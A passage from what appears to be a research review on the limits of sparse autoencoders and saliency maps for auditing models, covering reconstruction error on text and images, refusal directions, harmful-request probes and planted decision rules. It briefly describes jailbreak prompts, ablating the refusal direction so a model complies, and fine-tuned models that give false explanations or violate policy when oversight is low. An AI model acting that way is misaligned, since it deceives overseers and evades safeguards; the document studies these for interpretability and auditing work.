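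Engels and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones should still hold, because they compared squared errors without dividing by the variance and excluded the first 200 tokens of every passage. Their estimate of how much variance stays unexplained is less certain. At the next layer of the same model, content FVU is about 1.56 times total FVU for both small and large Gemma Scope dictionaries. If that ratio applied to their data, their curve of unexplained variance would keep its shape but level off at about 0.29 instead of 0.19.

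The gap that Koriagin and colleagues found between English and Russian on Qwen 2.5 7B is harder to judge. Their general SAE explained only 72% of the variance even on English, but it would have explained more if it had reconstructed a direction holding 99.9% of the variance. They may have left out the tokens with massive activations, in which case the gap is real. But if the SAE reconstructed those tokens badly, part of the gap could come from how often they occur in each language. Measuring content FVU for both languages would settle whether the gap is real.

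Noël's results cast more doubt on the comparison by Cho and colleagues, in which two dictionaries agreed on 93% of latents for code and mathematics but only 29% of those for function words. According to Noël, Cho and colleagues don't report the tokens at which they measured the effects. A word like "the" appears in so many places that latents from two dictionaries have far more chances to peak at different ones. Some of the difference between code and function words could therefore come from the choice of tokens, and repeating the comparison at shared tokens would show how much.

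## Are images explained worse than text?

Dictionaries trained only on text reconstruct images badly in several models, at least in the early layers. There is much less evidence that dictionaries trained on both text and images reconstruct images worse than text, but their latents seem harder to interpret on images.

### How an image becomes tokens

Many vision-language models follow the design of LLaVA, an open model that joins a vision encoder to a language model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) built several such models in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network called a projector converts these lists to the format the language model takes as input. The language model then processes the resulting 256 image tokens and the words of the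 user's question as one sequence, so researchers can apply an SAE to both kinds of token at any layer.

Each text token enters the model as one of a fixed set of vectors, but an image projector can output almost any vector. Image tokens may therefore point in directions that are rare in text and have no latents in a dictionary trained on text.

Training on both image and text tokens helps only if neither dominates. Suppose each example has 256 image tokens and 64 text tokens, with about the same error per token. Images then account for 80% of the loss, so most latents will go to reducing the error on images. In a mix that is mostly text, images would get fewer of the latents.

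### Text dictionaries on image tokens

Kravets and colleagues applied Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, which were trained on text, to the image tokens in their models. In the models based on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SAEs had high error on image tokens in the early layers, and these tokens activated unusually many latents. Image tokens came to resemble text tokens only near the end of the network. In the model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the error stayed high at every layer.

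These are raw squared errors, which depend on the size of the activations. If activations had twice the norm on image tokens as on text tokens, an SAE that missed the same fraction of both would have four times the squared error on images. More latents would also pass their activation thresholds on images. The results therefore don't show how much more of the variance goes unexplained on images.

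The improvement in Gemma's later layers may also come too late to be useful. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set all the image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in the early layers ruined the model's descriptions of images, but after layer 12 it hardly affected their coherence. By then, the model had apparently moved the information it needed from the image tokens to the text tokens. If the Gemma models work the same way, a text dictionary starts to fit the image tokens only when they have little effect on the output.

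### Changing the model to suit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues' remedy is to train the projector so that the text SAEs can reconstruct its output. They add the SAEs' error on image tokens to the usual training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + mean over chosen layers of ‖*x* − Sae(*x*)‖²

They applied this to the first five layers and left the SAEs, the vision encoder and the language model unchanged. Image tokens then had about the same error as text tokens from the first layer on, in both the Llama model and the Gemma models. On images unlike the training photographs, such as sketches and paintings, the average squared error was 6.49, compared with 6.92 for text.

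The labels of the active latents also fitted the images better. At each layer, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active latents and asked another language model whether any of their labels described something visible in the image. With Gemma 2 2B and Meta's DINOv2 encoder, the constraint roughly tripled the success rate, to 63% on images like the training data and 58% on unfamiliar ones. So in more than a third of cases, none of the three labels fitted the image, even when the error was as low as for text.

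To test whether these latents affect what the model reports, they edited the patches that showed an object, for example by subtracting the direction for "cat" or adding the one for "dog". In 100 attempts at removing an object, the edit failed 88 times without the constraint and 4 times with it. For replacing an object, failures fell from 97 to 13. Some of this improvement may come from differences in activation length, because they used the same edit strength in both cases and it would have less effect on longer activations.

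A latent can also have the right label but be active in the wrong place. With Gemma 2 2B and DINOv2, the patch that most strongly activated an object's latent was inside the box around that object 93% of the time, compared with only 20% with the CLIP encoder. An auditor using CLIP might correctly learn that the image contains a cat but wrongly conclude that the model locates the cat in a patch of sofa.

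The main drawback for an audit is that the constraint changes the model. If an auditor retrains a finished model's projector, the audit covers a different model, which may perform better or worse. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the Llama model with DINOv2 rose from 41.0 to 51.6, while Gemma 2 9B with CLIP fell from 49.6 to 44.2. The projector could also reduce the error by discarding visual details that the text dictionary can't express, which would leave those details unexplained.

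### Dictionaries trained on both

Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on a balanced mix of image and text tokens from LLaVA-NeXT. When they replaced only the image tokens with the SAEs' reconstructions, accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell slightly. When they replaced all tokens, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. By this measure, the SAEs covered text worse than images.

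Rajaram and colleagues suspect that the text result reflects a mismatch between the captions in the SAEs' training data and the multiple-choice questions in the test. The image result is also weaker than it looks, because the model hardly seems to use its image tokens after layer 12. The SAEs were for layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, so even a poor reconstruction in the last three might do little harm.

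*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) reports that SAEs trained on image and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL 7B explain over 99% of the variance. That figure could easily be misleading. The model is built on Qwen 2.5, and Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the 7B text model scored similarly high because of massive activations, even though they left a third of the content variance unexplained. We can't tell how well the SAEs for Qwen2.5-VL reconstruct what is in the image until someone measures their content FVU.

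Another approach is to compare SAEs trained on separate image and text encoders. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained SAEs on many such encoders and describe the errors as small. They model an encoder's output as a sum of attribute directions plus noise, and both the directions and the noise depend on the encoder and its training data. If an SAE has a higher error on an image encoder, the encoder may be noisier. The images in the test may also have more attributes than the captions, so a fixed number of active latents leaves more of them out. Such comparisons are therefore weak evidence about whether one model's images are harder to explain than its text.

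### The same concept in two places

A dictionary can reconstruct images and text equally well and still be hard to use, because it may represent one concept with different latents in each. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied this problem in CLIP and similar models, which produce one list of numbers for a whole image and one for a caption. They write a matching image *x* and caption *y* as

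*x* = *z*₁*φ*₁ + *z*₂*φ*₂ + …

*y* = *z*₁*ψ*₁ + *z*₂*ψ*₂ + …

Each *z* is the strength of a concept, which the image and caption share. The concept's directions *φ* and *ψ* may differ. If they do, and the dictionary is large enough, training reduces the error most by giving each direction its own latent.

Lee and colleagues trained separate SAEs on images and captions. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the latent in each SAE that best identified it. The average cosine distance between the two latents was 0.511, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Retraining an SAE also changes its directions, but by much less. When the researchers matched latents by how often they were active together, the distance was about 0.17 between two image SAEs or two text SAEs, and 0.56 between an image SAE and a text SAE.

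However, the distance between image and text was only about 0.27 for the 5% of latents that were most stable across training runs, so unstable latents may have inflated the overall figure. The stable latents may also represent common concepts, which Lee and colleagues expect CLIP's training to align most closely. In that case, rare concepts would be the most likely to be split.

Forcing the two directions to share a latent increases the error. The best shared direction lies halfway between them and loses a fraction (1 − *ρ*)/2 of the squared length in each modality, where *ρ* is their cosine similarity. For two directions at the average cosine distance of 0.511, *ρ* is 0.489 and the loss is about 26%.

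On real CLIP data, a shared SAE had a mean squared error of 0.090, and two separate SAEs with the same total number of parameters had 0.089. A penalty that encourages images and captions to use the same latents raised the error to 0.105. Letting images and text use separate latents therefore adds almost no reconstruction error, but it makes audits harder. An auditor who finds a latent for weapons in text and then monitors it on images might see no activation, because images of weapons activate a different latent.

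Lee and colleagues prefer to keep separate SAEs for images and text, then pair their latents by how often they are active on matching images and captions. This paired the right latents for 29 of the 65 objects, while a shared SAE used the same latent in both modalities for only 16. They have not tested the method on LLaVA-type models, where text and image tokens pass through the same layers.

### Separate banks of latents

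Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, did work with such models. Their design, MA-SAE, reserves 30% of the dictionary for image tokens and 30% for text tokens, and lets both use the remaining 40%. Each token activates up to 27 latents from its own bank and 37 from the shared one. The reconstruction loss gives the two modalities equal weight:

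loss = ½ × (mean squared error on images + mean squared error on text)

This stops the modality with more tokens from dominating, but the modality with larger activations still can. Another term encourages each shared latent to be active on an image when it is active on the accompanying text, and discourages latents from duplicating each other.

Liang and colleagues do not report the reconstruction error for each modality, so it is unclear whether equal weighting improved the coverage of images. They show, however, that the shared latents contain information about which objects are visible. They score each response by the fraction of its active shared latents that the image also activates. They tested this score on pairs of captions, one correct and the other with an object replaced by a plausible object that was not in the image. The correct caption scored higher in 88 to 91% of pairs, while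 a language model acting as judge chose it in 79%.

They also find less splitting than the CLIP results might suggest. In three vision-language models, between 91% and 99.6% of an ordinary SAE's latents were active on both images and text. But a latent can mean one thing in images and another in text, so this doesn't rule out split concepts.

### Good reconstruction, unclear latents

The evidence that images have less coherent latents comes from scores of how similar the inputs that activate each latent are. Liang and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP:

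| Model | Ordinary SAE, images | Ordinary SAE, text | MA-SAE, images | MA-SAE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.467 | 0.618 | 0.651 | 0.696 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.459 | 0.617 | 0.652 | 0.698 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.532 | 0.631 | 0.650 | 0.695 |

MA-SAE narrows the gap, but its scores cover only the shared bank and leave out the image-only latents, which often respond to backgrounds and other things that captions don't mention. Liao and colleagues found a larger gap in Qwen2.5-VL, with scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text at layer 15. These comparisons all need a baseline, because two random captions may score as more similar than two random images.

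Whether a latent can be named also depends on the method. When Liao and colleagues showed a vision-language model the image regions that activate a latent and asked for their common theme, it produced a valid summary for 66.4% of latents at layer 5. The rate rose to 98.8% when the model described each region separately and a language model then summarised the descriptions. A valid summary can still be wrong, but many latents that seemed impossible to name may only have needed a better method.

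Liao and colleagues also tried to improve the latents themselves. They grouped nearby patches that attend to each other and penalised latents for being active in several groups. At layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and the best-matching group rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Part of this gain was to be expected, because they used the same grouping method to train the latents and to test them.

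The clearest evidence of poor reconstruction so far is for text dictionaries on early image tokens. For mixed dictionaries, there is better evidence that latents are unclear than that reconstruction is poor. To test whether mixed dictionaries also reconstruct images badly, researchers could measure content FVU for image and text tokens at the same early layer, scoring outlier patches separately. They should measure variance around each modality's own mean, or the SAE will score better merely for distinguishing images from words. They should also replace the image tokens with their reconstructions, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from replacing every image token with the average one. If the two losses were similar, the SAE would be missing most of the visual information the model uses.

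To compare fairly how well image and text latents can be named, researchers could label each latent using half of its examples, then use the label to predict its activity on the other half. They would use the same procedure for images and text, with shuffled labels as a baseline. If image tokens had low reconstruction error but the labels of image latents predicted activity poorly, larger dictionaries would be unlikely to help much. If the error was high, researchers could train extra latents on the image errors, as Koriagin and colleagues did for Russian text, to see whether the dictionary was only missing visual concepts.

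## Does the unexplained part carry the model's decisions?

What SAEs leave out affects models' predictions, and in at least one case it included part of a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. But nobody seems to have shown that the worst-explained tokens matter most to a model's decisions. Much of the evidence that might seem to support this claim shows only that a tool failed to reveal a decision, which can happen for several reasons.

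### Three places to look

Suppose a model refuses a request because it has recognised that the user wants to build a weapon, but an auditor using an SAE finds no sign of this. A better dictionary would help if the information is in the reconstruction error. Better labels would help if it is in the reconstruction but spread over dozens of latents whose labels are unrelated to weapons. The dictionary might also have a latent for weapons that the auditor overlooked, in which case a better search would help.

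Researchers can tell these cases apart by running the same test on the activation, the reconstruction and the error. One such test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in its input by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because an activation *x* is the sum of its reconstruction and its error *e*, a probe's score on *x* splits exactly:

*w* · *x* = *w* · Sae(*x*) + *w* · *e*

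If a probe gives a prompt a harmfulness score of 5, with 1 coming from the reconstruction and 4 from the error, the probe relies mostly on the error for that prompt. The reconstruction may still contain the same information in another direction, so researchers should also train a new probe on the reconstruction.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can take two prompts that lead to different decisions and swap only their errors at one token. If the decision changes, the error contained something the model uses. They can then swap only the reconstructions. Either swap might change the decision by itself, or it might take both.

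In the simplest cases, the results would look like this:

| Where the information is | Probe on the whole reconstruction | Probe on a few latents with relevant labels | Exchanging the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Fails | Fails | Changes the decision |
| Latents without useful labels | Works | Fails | Has no effect |
| Labelled latents that the auditor overlooked | Works | Works | Has no effect |

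A sensible label on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent doesn't prove that the model uses that latent. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random directions or random patterns of activity matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability. Researchers therefore also have to delete or change the labelled latents and check that the model's decision changes accordingly.

### Errors compared with random changes

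Engels and colleagues found that restoring either part of the error repairs the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Errors might still do more damage than other changes of the same size.

In GPT-2 small, SAE reconstruction errors appeared to affect the model's predictions much more than random errors of the same size. Replacing residual stream activations with SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer, as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original activations. These figures compare changes in KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

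The excess damage was widespread but very uneven. In a closer look at single tokens, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random change, but many others did far more. Tokens with a large excess at one layer tended to have a large excess at other layers too. Token frequency didn't predict the excess, and the same token could have a small excess in one context and a large one in another.

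Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a random change falls mostly along directions that have little effect on the model. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. If the model responded to changes along only 100 directions, about 13% of a random change's squared length would lie along them. For an SAE error lying wholly within those directions, the share would be nearly eight times as large, even if nothing else about the error were special.

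They therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the random change. They also tried the difference between two real activations. An earlier baseline had moved each activation towards another one, which partly erased the original and so exaggerated the effect. With the new baselines, the excess mostly disappeared. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the artificial changes had nearly the same effect, though the match varied between layers.

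This result makes the errors look ordinary, but they still change predictions about as much as other realistic changes of their size, so they must contain something the model uses. The correction is based on averages over two million tokens, so it doesn't show whether the errors on some tokens still do unusual damage. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that an average may oversimplify.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also suggests that reconstructions are fairly normal activations. When researchers gradually moved one activation towards another, the model's output changed sharply at almost the same point whether the target was the real activation or its reconstruction. The small difference was systematic, and the paper attributes it to lost information.

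### Large errors with small effects

The size of an SAE's reconstruction error can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues train SAEs to preserve the model's final output, because they worry that ordinary SAEs may learn the structure of the dataset more than the network's computation. Lee and Heimersheim found that these end-to-end SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but change the model's predictions little. Moving an activation in the direction of such an error had little effect up to a distance of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

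In another design, deleting the error even improved the model's predictions. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, choose a layer separately for each token, using the score

*s* = *g* · *x*

where *x* is the activation at that layer and *g* is the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each number on the log probability of the next token. The score estimates how much that log probability would fall if the activation were zero. They pick the layer with the highest score and train a single SAE on the activations they have picked.

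On Llama 3.2 1B, substituting these reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. The loss fell by about the same amount when Zeng and colleagues chose layers using the model's own top guess instead of the true next token, so the improvement didn't come from access to the right answer.

The improvement came entirely from tokens that the original model had already predicted correctly, where the loss fell by 0.438, while it rose by 0.144 on the others. The reconstructions seem to make the model more confident in its existing top predictions. Their KL divergence from the original predictions was also about 4.5 times that of the TopK SAE. An auditor needs to know what the model does, including its mistakes and uncertainty, so a reconstruction that improves the predictions may be a worse guide than one that makes them slightly worse.

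Zeng and colleagues then split each error into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The part along the gradient averaged only about 1% of the error's length, less than the 1.8% expected by chance, yet restoring it lowered the loss by a further 0.111. Such a small part would barely affect a score like FVU.

Restoring the part at right angles to the gradient raised the loss by 0.330, even though Zeng and colleagues describe this part as orthogonal to the prediction. The gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, and these errors are large enough to affect the output in ways it misses. The gradient also concerns the next token, so a decision to deceive a user several sentences later could depend on quite different directions.

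### Probes for harmful requests

Predictions on ordinary text are weak evidence about any particular decision. In one of the closest approaches to the test of the three places, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests from activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. A harder test used prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes had not seen.

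A probe on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on the harder test. No probe on a single latent could fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents fit them and did well on similar prompts. However, these probes and a probe on the whole reconstruction were distinctly worse on the harder test.

The result for the whole reconstruction is the most informative because that probe can use every active latent, whatever its label. Poor labels or an inattentive reader therefore can't explain the shortfall. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard relevant information. Alternatively, the reconstruction might keep the information in a form that a linear probe can't extract. A probe on the reconstruction error would help to distinguish between these explanations. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones.

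They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model. An ordinary probe could then succeed by combining many concepts, while a small set of latents would not be enough. That might explain why 20 latents did badly, but it explains less well why the whole reconstruction also did badly.

A bigger problem with treating this as evidence about decisions is that a prompt kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak worked and the model complied. The probes were detecting a fact about the prompt that the model may not have acted on. Some of the information the SAEs discarded could therefore have had no effect on the model's decisions.

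Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on many more probing problems. Simple methods without SAEs did about as well, even on tasks where SAEs had first looked useful, such as spotting spurious correlations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may not be a good proxy for performance on such tasks. After results like these, the Google DeepMind team gave less priority to SAE research. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the team's move towards simpler methods that it can test on concrete safety problems.

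### The direction behind refusals

Refusal offers a better test, because researchers have found a direction in a chat model's activations that affects whether the model refuses. They compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing it makes the model comply with many requests that it would otherwise refuse.

Researchers can make the same subtraction with an SAE's reconstructions. If *r* is the original refusal direction and *r*′ is the reconstructed one, then

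*r* − *r*′ = average error on harmful instructions − average error on harmless ones

Anything missing from the reconstructed direction must therefore be in the error.

SAEs that explain similar amounts of variance can differ widely in how well they capture the direction behind a model's refusals. Two SAEs for a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. On conversations, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat SAE 81%. But the web-text SAE reconstructed the refusal direction much less faithfully, and it needed more than 32 latents to approximate the direction as well as a single latent from the chat SAE did.

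The latents showed a similar pattern. Two of the web-text SAE's three most relevant latents seemed to respond to the ends of chatbot replies and to line breaks in texts about chemistry. The chat SAE's most relevant latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. On 100 harmful instructions, removing that latent's direction throughout the model prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction.

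With the web-text SAE, some of the information was in the error, and the rest was scattered over latents with unhelpful meanings. This is good evidence that an SAE with a good average score can miss information that the model's decision depends on. But training on more suitable text put much of that information into one readable latent, just as adding latents closed the gap on Russian text for Koriagin and colleagues. The choice of text even mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

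The experiment used one very small model and a single SAE of each kind, so luck in training could explain some of the difference. The refusal direction is also an imperfect standard. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although pushing the model along any of them makes it refuse more. An SAE might capture one of these directions and miss another.

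### Planted decision rules

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether tools help an investigator work out how a model decides. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B into 720 models, each with a known rule for answering yes or no from ten labelled facts. Depending on the scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. For example, a model might violate the policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

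A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, another third learned to give false explanations based on irrelevant facts, and the rest had no training in explaining their decisions. This split was meant to separate what a tool finds inside a model from what anyone could learn by asking it.

The investigator, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output on the same inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then used the rule to predict the model's answers on 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The last column gives the investigator's F1 score for identifying the facts in the rule. F1 penalises both missing facts and wrong ones.

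| Extra information | Accuracy, no explanation training | Accuracy, truthful models | Accuracy, untruthful models | F1, no explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
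| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |

The gradient method scores each fact by how much small changes to the tokens stating it shift the model's preference for yes over no. Together, this method and relevance patching, a related method, improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, while SAE latents and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful and lowered accuracy when they weren't.

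The advantage of relevance patching grew to about 10 points when the investigator had only three examples and no truthful explanation. When the rules used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%. Even the gradient method did only about as well as a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples. The program scored 77.1% on models without explanation training and 78.5% on untruthful ones.

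Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores depended on. For the 80 car-buying models without explanation training (or an equivalent set of 80), they scored five of the facts with each tool and split the variation in the scores by source. Whether a fact was in the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained, compared with 19.0% for the gradient method and at most 2.1% for the SAE scores. The probability that a fact in the rule would score higher than one outside it was above 79% for both gradient methods and about 50%, or chance, for the SAE scores.

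The experiment doesn't show whether the rules were in the reconstruction error. The SAE scores mostly add up the activity of latents whose labels mention a fact. A latent for colour should be active whenever the text gives the car's colour, whether or not the model's decision depends on it. If other latents represented the rule but had unrelated labels, these scores would miss them. The rule could also have been in the error, since the SAEs came from the ready-made Gemma Scope set and weren't trained on the fine-tuned models.

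By a theorem in the same paper, a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information its output adds about the model's answer. A tool that adds no information therefore can't help. But if GPT-5.1 doesn't benefit from a tool, that doesn't prove the tool adds no information, because GPT-5.1 may fail to use it. Claude Code also failed to turn SAE latents into a useful signal in an automated search that tried 78 variants over about 25 hours. This makes it less likely that a slightly better presentation would have been enough.

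One further calculation on these models would help to locate the rule. If *g* is the gradient of the model's preference for yes over no at the layer with the SAE, then

*g* · *x* = *g* · Sae(*x*) + *g* · *e*

The last term estimates how much of the preference passes through the error. If it were large for the facts in the rule and small for the others, the error would be the likely location. If it were small for both, better labels would be more likely to help than a better dictionary.

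### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing records what it leaves unexplained. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to trace the steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach an answer. The method replaces the model's MLPs with 30 million features, which work much like an SAE's latents. These features don't reproduce the MLPs' output exactly, so the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes". Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show where the explanation is incomplete.

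In the best cases, the decision clearly depends on the explained part. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then answers Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

Such cases are a minority. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it was tried on, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic gives the same warning about short, simple prompts. The other three quarters don't necessarily involve decisions that pass through error nodes, because the method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, and some of its graphs are very complex.

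When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme word before the model began the line, but only in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words.

### Error and effect on the same tokens

The evidence supports the claim that an SAE's error can include something a decision depends on, but not the stronger claim that the worst-explained regions hold the most decision-relevant content. End-to-end SAEs are evidence against the stronger claim as a general rule, because their errors are large but have little effect.

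To test the stronger version, researchers would have to measure error and causal effect on the same tokens. The models from Zhong and colleagues would be well suited to this, because their rules are known. For each token, researchers could calculate

*U* = ‖*x* − Sae(*x*)‖² ÷ ‖*x* − μ‖²

*E* = |*m*(*x*) − *m*(Sae(*x*))|

*U* is the unexplained share, preferably measured outside the dominant direction so that massive activations don't distort it. *m* is the model's raw score for yes minus its score for no, so *E* measures how deleting the error at that token alone affects the decision.

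Larger errors tend to have larger effects whatever they contain. Researchers therefore need to compare the error's effect, *E*, with *R*, the average effect of realistic random changes of the same length, like those Lee and Heimersheim used. Suppose a well-explained token has *E* = 0.2 and *R* = 0.2, while a badly explained one has *E* = 1.5 and *R* = 0.5. The ratio *E*/*R* rises from 1 to 3, so the second token's error matters more than its size would suggest. The stronger hypothesis predicts this pattern across many tokens. If the ratio stayed near 1 everywhere, errors on badly explained tokens would matter more only because more of the activation was missing.

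Researchers could then take pairs of inputs that differ in one fact and get opposite answers, and swap only the errors on the tokens that state that fact. As a control, they would swap the errors on tokens that state facts outside the rule. If the answer flipped for facts in the rule but not for the others, the error would contain part of the rule. Repeating the experiment with SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models would show whether the gap was specific to the ready-made dictionary, as much of the gap in the refusal direction was.

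## Saliency maps: which cases and which people get poor explanations

Saliency maps match experts' markings worst when a finding is small or irregularly shaped. Several explanation methods also approximate a model less closely for some groups of people than for others, though the worse-off group isn't always the minority. So far, researchers have linked these gaps to harmful decisions only through simulations and invented examples.

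### How the methods score an input

The simplest gradient-based map gives each pixel the score

*sᵢ* = ∂*f*(*x*) ÷ ∂*xᵢ*

where *f*(*x*) is the model's output for, say, pneumonia, and *xᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i*. As in the gradient method that Zhong and colleagues tested on planted decision rules, a large score means that the output is sensitive to that part of the input.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image model, where each learned pattern has its own small grid of values. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the output with respect to the grid's values, adds up the weighted grids, and stretches the result over the whole image. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found Grad-CAM in 31 of 127 studies, compared with three for SHAP and one for LIME, two other explanation methods.

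LIME and SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results by minimizing

sum of *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *w* · *z* − *b*)²

Here *z* lists the features of one copy, *π*(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and *b* is a constant. The weights *w* are the explanation. Researchers call the linear model a local surrogate because it stands in for the real model near that case.

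SHAP scores each feature by its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a loan model's output is 0.2 with no information, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with payment history alone and 0.8 with both. Income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4. Payment history gets 0.2 by the same method. The two scores add up to 0.6, the difference between the output with both features (0.8) and the output with neither (0.2).

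### Agreement with an expert and with the model

Researchers often compare a map with an expert's marking using intersection over union (IoU), the area both mark divided by the area at least one marks. If each marks 100 pixels and 50 are the same, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. The hit rate is more lenient because it only requires the map's highest point to fall inside the expert's marking.

Deletion tests don't require an expert; researchers remove the words or pixels with the highest scores and measure how much the model's probability for its answer falls. But a sentence with missing words is unlike the model's training text, so the probability might fall for that reason alone. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses a softer test that masks part of each word's representation in proportion to its score. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai,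 Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) instead adds a little noise to everything except the five highest-scoring features, which should hardly change the prediction if the explanation is right.

For a surrogate, researchers can measure fidelity, for example as the share of cases in which its answer matches the model's.

Fidelity and deletion tests compare the explanation with the model, while overlap scores compare it with an expert's marking. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the label and score zero against a radiologist's marking of the lung. An unfaithful map that highlighted the lung would score well and hide the fault. Poor overlap is also ambiguous. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that the model may be relying on the wrong region,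 the map may misrepresent which region the model uses, or both.

### Small and irregular findings on chest X-rays

Saporta and colleagues applied seven saliency methods to models that detect ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Two radiologists marked the findings to provide a reference, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. The main comparison covered only findings that the model had correctly detected.

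Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but on average its overlap with the reference was 27% worse than the benchmark radiologists' and its hit rate 29% worse. Its overlap was 76% worse than theirs for lung lesions but 56% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The model was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes, yet Grad-CAM's highest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

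Overlap was better for large findings and worse for elongated or irregular ones. The effect of having several separate findings is less clear. Grad-CAM's own scores did not change significantly, but the gap in hit rate between Grad-CAM and the radiologists widened. The abstract of the journal version of *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) mentions only size and shape.

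Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid causes the gap. The grid had 14 by 14 cells and a typical X-ray is about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell covers a square about 143 pixels wide. A lesion 50 pixels wide would fill only an eighth of a cell, and no map at that resolution could outline it. If this is the main cause, the gap reflects a limit of the method and is weak evidence about which parts of the image the model uses.

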